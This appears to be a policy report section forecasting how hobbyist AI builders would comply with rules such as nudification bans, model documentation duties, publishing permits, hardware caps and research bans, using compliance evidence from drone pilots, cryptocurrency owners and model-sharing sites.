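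The requirement for safety measures could affect hobbyists who have no interest in pornography. Someone who puts a general image-editing app online for free may now have to stop visitors from using it to undress people. The measures can include designing prompts safely or detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Judging by the AI Forensics audit, hardly any apps on Hugging Face had such measures in the summer, and many owners may not know they need them. In this respect the ban is more like a duty to register than a ban on deepfakes.

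The ban probably has less effect on people who share only adapters, because it applies to AI systems, and a file that can't generate anything without a separate model may not count as one. Someone who makes deepfakes for private purposes isn't a deployer, so his conduct is a matter for national criminal law. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the final version may settle some of these questions.

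The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, and the operators of popular commercial sites are not typical hobbyists. AI Forensics has built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face app will produce nudified images. Repeating that test every few months would be an easy way to check whether the apps' publishers are complying.

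## What the evidence predicts for five kinds of restriction on AI development

The six communities differ in how visible violations are, whether a firm or service can enforce the rule, what compliance costs, whether people think the rule is fair, and how strong their own norms are:

| Community and rule | Visibility of violations | Control point | Cost of complying | Perceived fairness | Community norms | Observed compliance |
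| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone pilots: Remote ID | Low, since a silent drone is hard to detect | A few manufacturers | Almost none if built in, otherwise about $130 | Mixed | Strong in model aircraft clubs | 9% of recreational registrations without built-in Remote ID listed a module |
| DIY biologists: safety rules | High in shared laboratories, low at home | Laboratories and kit sellers | Moderate | High for their own rules, mixed for official ones | Strong, except among self-experimenters | No rate; probably high in shared laboratories |
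| Cryptocurrency owners: tax reporting | High on domestic exchanges, low elsewhere | Exchanges | An evening's paperwork, plus any tax | Unknown | Weak | 12% of Norwegian owners declared |
| Volunteer Linux developers: age signal | High | Large distributions | High for small projects | Low | Strong, and often opposed to the rule | Untested; 3 of the 7 projects that took a position refused or withdrew |
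| Model sharers: licence terms | High, but few people check | Repositories | A few minutes | Unclear | Weak | 3% of permissively licensed models had the licence text and copyright notice |
| Deepfake model makers: bans | High on public sites | Repositories and payment firms | None | High among the public, low on the forums | Opposed to the rule | No rate; about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted soon reappeared |

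The entries for fairness and norms are mostly judgements, because hardly anyone has surveyed these groups about either. Six communities are also too few to separate the effects of five features. Still, visibility alone seems to achieve little. Anyone can see that a model lacks its licence text, and the Norwegian tax agency had customers' trading records, yet most people in both groups didn't comply. Strong norms help only when they agree with the rule. People complied most when a manufacturer or website did the work for them, or when someone in the same room could stop them.

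The five forecasts for hobbyist AI builders assume that penalties for individuals will stay rare and that police won't search homes without a specific reason. The percentages are judgements, but they are precise enough for later evidence to prove them wrong.

### Documentation for every published model

Suppose a law requires everyone who publishes a model to state its licence, its training data and the model it was built from. If the upload form required these facts and fine-tuning software filled most of them in, more than 90% of new uploads would probably include them within a year. If hobbyists had to send the same facts to a regulator themselves, fewer than 20% probably would. Most of the others wouldn't know about the duty or would never get round to it, and very few would be refusing in protest. When stating a licence was optional, 65% of the model repositories on Hugging Face had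 no licence, according to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024).

Compliance would also vary between questions on the same form. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" that covers a model's ancestry, its safety training and an evaluation of how safely it operates. Software can record the ancestry, but hobbyists would have to do the evaluation themselves, and many would enter whatever the form accepted.

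People who want to avoid attention would comply least. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models on eight sites whose makers openly advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Many of these models generate ordinary pornography or copyrighted cartoon characters, so the study is more about breaking sites' rules than breaking the law. Hugging Face held archived copies of some of them in 942 repositories, 80% of which had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad models, and users are less likely to report a file without a description. If descriptions were mandatory, these uploaders would probably write false ones.

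The safest of the five predictions is that hobbyists will comply more often with an automatic duty than with one that requires a separate step, because drone pilots, taxpayers and model sharers all behaved this way. The prediction would be wrong if more than half of hobbyist publishers filed with a regulator within a year, without prompts from the repository or widespread fines.

### A permit to publish weights

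A law requiring a government permit to publish weights would demand much more. Few hobbyists would apply, and most would stop publishing openly once Hugging Face and similar sites began rejecting uploads without a permit. People who publish under their real names and have careers to protect would stop first, as some cryptocurrency developers did after the Samourai arrests. Others would pass files to friends, and a small group would publish anonymously on foreign sites.

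Defiance is more likely under a rule that requires permission than under the other four, because many programmers object to having to ask at all. Some would publish models in protest, much as Digg users posted the HD DVD encryption key in 2007. Thousands of people might join the protest for a week without changing how many of them publish models regularly.

Legislators could restrict who downloads a model instead of who publishes it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of models above a danger threshold let only researchers whose credentials they have checked download them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes how Hugging Face already lets publishers restrict access, though they often ask only for a username and email address. Checking credentials would exclude nearly all hobbyists, who would comply because they couldn't get the model. But the restriction would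 fail completely if one approved researcher leaked the weights.

We can be fairly confident that fewer people would publish on the large sites, but how much they would share privately can't be predicted. The forecast would be wrong if, a year after the law, most people who had previously published models held permits, or if uploads from the country across all public sites had fallen by less than a quarter.

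### A ban on one category of model

Compliance with a ban on one category of model depends on how many people want that kind of model. Most hobbyists don't want to make deepfakes of their classmates, so they would obey a ban on models for that purpose without changing what they do. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would affect many people who use them for ordinary work and see nothing wrong with that. Downloads of these models would probably drop sharply and then recover over some months, as file sharing did in Sweden, unless officials publicly caught someone.

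Either kind of forbidden model would disappear from large sites that cooperate but remain on sites that don't. On 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people, Civitai tightened its other content rules. The next day, many models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, a site that indexes copies and links and publishes no content policy. They made up nearly half of the models in Wang and colleagues' study that appeared on any of the eight sites that month.

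Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new policy influenced developers' choice of platform. But developers created almost as many of these models on Civitai in May (446) as in April (451), so this looks more like archivists saving files than developers leaving.

By the end of May 2026, 997 of the 8,318 models on CivArchive (12%) were no longer on Civitai, their original host, but people could still get them through the archive. This shows that deleting a popular model from one site seldom makes it unavailable. The 12% is not a survival rate for banned models, because nobody knows how many the archivists missed.

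Copies of banned models would almost certainly survive a ban. The prediction that downloads of a popular category would recover is less certain, because it relies heavily on evidence from one Swedish law about a different kind of file. Researchers could test whether copies survive by listing 1,000 models before they are banned and searching public sites and archives for them a year later. If they found fewer than 100, the prediction that copies survive would look wrong.

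### Registering or capping home hardware

Beijing took an extreme approach to privately owned hardware. From 1 May 2026 the city banned drone sales. Owners could keep their drones under strict conditions but had to register them under their real names. In late June a small aircraft crashed into a skyscraper, killing the pilot and injuring 13 others. In September the city announced a ban on possessing drones, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026).

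According to The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026), the ban came into force on 15 November and covers the whole municipality, an area about half the size of Belgium. Officials can seize drones and fine online marketplaces up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and they grant exceptions only after a security assessment, according to Radar Digital's *Beijing bans drone possession and restricts online sales* (2026). DroneLife reported that owners were selling their drones before the deadline. Selling a drone to someone outside Beijing complies with the ban, but the buyer can still fly it there.

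If a Western government required people to register powerful graphics cards, compliance would depend on when people bought their cards. Shops could register nearly every new card at the till. Most owners of existing cards would do nothing, and many are gamers who would not realize that a law on AI applied to them. Well-informed owners would also have a reason to hesitate after what happened in Beijing. People there registered their drones in May, which gave the city a record of who owned them, and learned in September that they would have to get rid of them.

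Compliance with a cap on hardware could be almost perfect simply because few hobbyists can afford to break it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on frontier AI development needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. It would let a private owner keep sixteen H100 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each when new, without monitoring. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, sixteen would take about five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

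The few people near the cap would probably stay just under it or divide their chips among friends. Inspectors would then find many owners with exactly sixteen chips, much as the drone market has many models just under 250 grams. People would comply much less with a cap low enough to affect ordinary home computers, because they can sell used cards to one another without going through a shop.

We are fairly confident in the predicted contrast between new and existing hardware. A regulator could test it by comparing its register with sales records. The prediction would be wrong if, within a year of the law taking effect, owners had registered more than half of the cards sold in the two years before it took effect.

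### A ban on training or research at home

A ban on research that makes AI training more efficient would be the hardest of the five rules to enforce. A hobbyist who finds a way to train her ghost-story model in half the time may have broken the ban without realising. Nobody else would know unless she told them, and she doesn't need a repository, a shop or a cloud company.

People with jobs in AI would probably stop publishing such work, and some would stop doing it, because a conviction could end their careers. Others would stop because they believed the work was dangerous. Most of the remaining hobbyists would probably carry on at home and say less about it. A ban on large training runs is different, because almost everyone who wants to do one has to rent chips from a company that can refuse.

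*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Barnett, who works at MIRI, notes that relatively few people can currently push the frontier forward, which makes this more practical than it sounds. But a list of leading researchers wouldn't include an unknown hobbyist with a good idea. Barnett also expects restrictions aimed at people to be far less effective if AI systems can do the research.

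Published work would almost certainly fall more than private work. The number of people who would continue is much less certain, because there is no compliance rate from any of the six communities for something people do alone and unobserved.

Researchers could estimate how many people have continued the banned research by using a later form of a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Each person is asked whether they have continued and secretly tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because the coin landed heads. The other 10 came from the roughly 50 people who had to tell the truth, so about 20% have continued. A result that low among people who had done the research before the ban would refute the prediction that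 most would carry on.

### What 1,000 violators can do

If a country had 100,000 hobbyist AI builders and 99% of them obeyed a rule, 1,000 would still break it. That compliance rate would be higher than almost any in the comparison table.

If the rule requires documentation, this is a success. People can find out where 99,000 builders' models came from and avoid the rest. Each extra person who complies adds a little to the benefit, and no single violator can undo it. Deepfakes are similar because each maker harms particular victims, though the harm is far worse.

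A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause is different. Suppose each violator has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing one, independently of the others. With 1,000 violators, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%:

| Compliance | Violators | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
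| 99% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

The actual outcome could be worse, because people who want to cause harm are unlikely to obey. If ten of the 100,000 builders were willing to commit mass murder, all ten might be among the 1,000 violators. 99% compliance would then prevent many accidents but no attacks.

Deterrence research is of little help with these ten people because it deals with average behaviour. A penalty that deters most offenders may have no effect on someone who expects to die or believes he is saving the world. If a model could let one person cause a catastrophe, a government would have to prevent people from obtaining it. Barnett similarly argues that governments should prevent such models from being trained, because nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

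The calculation applies only if one person with a home computer can do enormous damage, so it does not support extreme measures against ordinary models. A government that wants to restrict a kind of model on these grounds should have to show that such damage is plausible.

### Duties on hosts, chip sellers and cloud companies

Most of the evidence favours duties on companies over threats to individuals. A few firms are easier to find, inform and fine than 100,000 hobbyists, and they can change what happens by default. People with quite different politics have reached this view. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes much AI regulation, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, defends open-source developers and argues that duties should match what someone knows and controls.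 By that standard, a volunteer who can't see what users do with her model should have fewer duties than the company that hosts it.

Companies are most useful when they perform a duty or block a violation themselves, rather than just giving an agency information about their customers. Danish exchanges gave the tax agency their customers' records, and more than 90% of sellers still reported nothing. A cloud company that sends an agency the names of its large customers might similarly change very little, but one that refuses to rent thousands of chips to a customer it can't identify prevents the training run.

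In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which illustrates both the power and the limits of this approach. The government lifted the restriction after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

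A site that ignores the rules may still depend on one that follows them. CivArchive usually links to models rather than storing them. For about a quarter of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found there, it linked to copies that 424 accounts had uploaded to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could review that many accounts fairly easily, but the archivists could then move the files to another host.

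Threatening individuals with punishment still makes sense for a few prolific suppliers, such as the most active uploaders of deepfake models, but much less sense for thousands of people who each downloaded one file.

### Copies, foreign sites and cheaper training

Duties on companies come too late for models that people already have. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary external drive. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, and one that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. A check before release is therefore much more useful for dangerous models than a takedown duty afterwards.

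Foreign supply is a serious problem for a ban in one country. Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more openness and sharing in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also stressed security and control, and thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. If China restricted its releases, hobbyists everywhere would have fewer new models to download.

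Lawfare reports that American politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hugging Face would probably remove them, and determined users would download them from Chinese sites instead. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad export controls could likewise push activity to other countries and cause officials to lose track of where models go. That's plausible, but not all users would turn to foreign sources. When one booter's PayPal customers could no longer pay that way, only 11% switched to Bitcoin, and many casual users of AI models would likewise settle for something legal and convenient.

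Falling hardware needs could eventually undermine controls on chips and cloud computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that more efficient methods are making AI cheaper and available on more devices. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a model today takes 10²⁴ operations to train, or about 320 years on the home graphics card assumed earlier. If the number of operations needed for equal ability falls threefold a year, the same card will be able to train such a model in one year a little over five years from now. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the card will reach that point in about 17 months. These figures ignore faster cards, which would shorten the wait. But some efficiency gains may appear only in very large training runs, in which case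 home builders would catch up more slowly.

Controls on chips and cloud companies would therefore become less effective over time. Barnett concludes that they would probably become unworkable if one consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He recommends acting early by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, encouraging them to rent computing power in the cloud, and building location tracking into new chips. The ban on efficiency research in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to slow the decline in hardware needs, but it is the rule hobbyists could most easily break unnoticed.

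### Free expression and privacy

In the United States, a permit requirement for publishing model weights would face a constitutional challenge. When Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written, the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech. According to a Lawfare article that recounts the case, the distribution of model weights has no such general protection. But according to another Lawfare article, language models are a form of "pure speech" that deserves strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply.

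Placing the duty on a host may avoid a confrontation with the hobbyist, but a host that risks a fine for keeping a model and loses almost nothing by deleting it will tend to delete too much. Hugging Face removed models related to Xi in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". It also redacted the public record of a takedown request and partly restored it only after press coverage, according to Gorwa and Veale. Hobbyists would need a way to appeal, and the public would need a record of what hosts had removed and why.

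Privacy is a strong objection to identity checks. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Moving people from home computers to the cloud can also reduce privacy because, as Slater notes, people who run software on their own machines can keep sensitive data there. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on her diary or medical records has a good reason not to send them to a cloud company.

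These objections also affect compliance. A host can make people follow a rule they consider unfair, but those people can still complain to legislators, as Linux developers did. A narrow duty on hosts, such as blocking models made to produce child abuse images, is more likely to last than a requirement to check identity for every download.

### Scanning public repositories

A repository could raise the certainty of detection by automatically scanning every upload. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify each model's purpose from its description and example pictures. Measured against human experts on a sample of 500, it found 94% of the prohibited or restricted uses, and 88% of its flags were correct. An uploader can defeat such a scanner by describing the model falsely or not at all. The team also found 66 models whose names disguised sensitive words, for instance by replacing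 letters with symbols.

Sites could also share hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, so that a model banned on one site would be recognisable on the others. This would work well against archivists who re-upload files unchanged. For example, two Hugging Face repositories held what appeared to be the same 9,982 files. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so anyone who knows about the check can evade it. Running each model and examining its output would be harder to evade but much more expensive.

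A scanner could easily flag more innocent uploaders than guilty ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a site receives a million uploads a year and 1,000 are forbidden models. A scanner that detects 94% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would catch 940 forbidden models and 9,990 lawful ones. Automatically deleting every flagged upload would punish more than ten innocent people for each offender. The site would need human reviewers, who would check about 11,000 uploads instead of a million.

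Scanning could raise the chance of detection on a public site from almost nothing to well above 30%, the level at which people start to take a risk seriously, according to an estimate Tyler cites. But an uploader whose model is found has little to fear if she loses only the file and can try again under another name.

Some activity would move to private channels, but private groups would probably not replace all the public sharing, because many uploaders want thanks, followers and a place on a leaderboard, and a chat group of fifty people offers less of these. It is reasonable to expect public violations to fall by more than half and private sharing to grow by a smaller amount. That would be a clear improvement for deepfakes, but it might do more harm than good for a model that one person could use to cause a catastrophe, because the people who moved would be the most determined and officials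 would find it harder to see what they were doing.

Nobody can count private sharing directly, but private groups have to recruit newcomers somewhere. Wang and colleagues found that many developers already link to social media, paid sites and messaging channels in their model descriptions. If several sites introduced scanning in different months, researchers could check whether links to private groups increased on each site soon after scanning began there.
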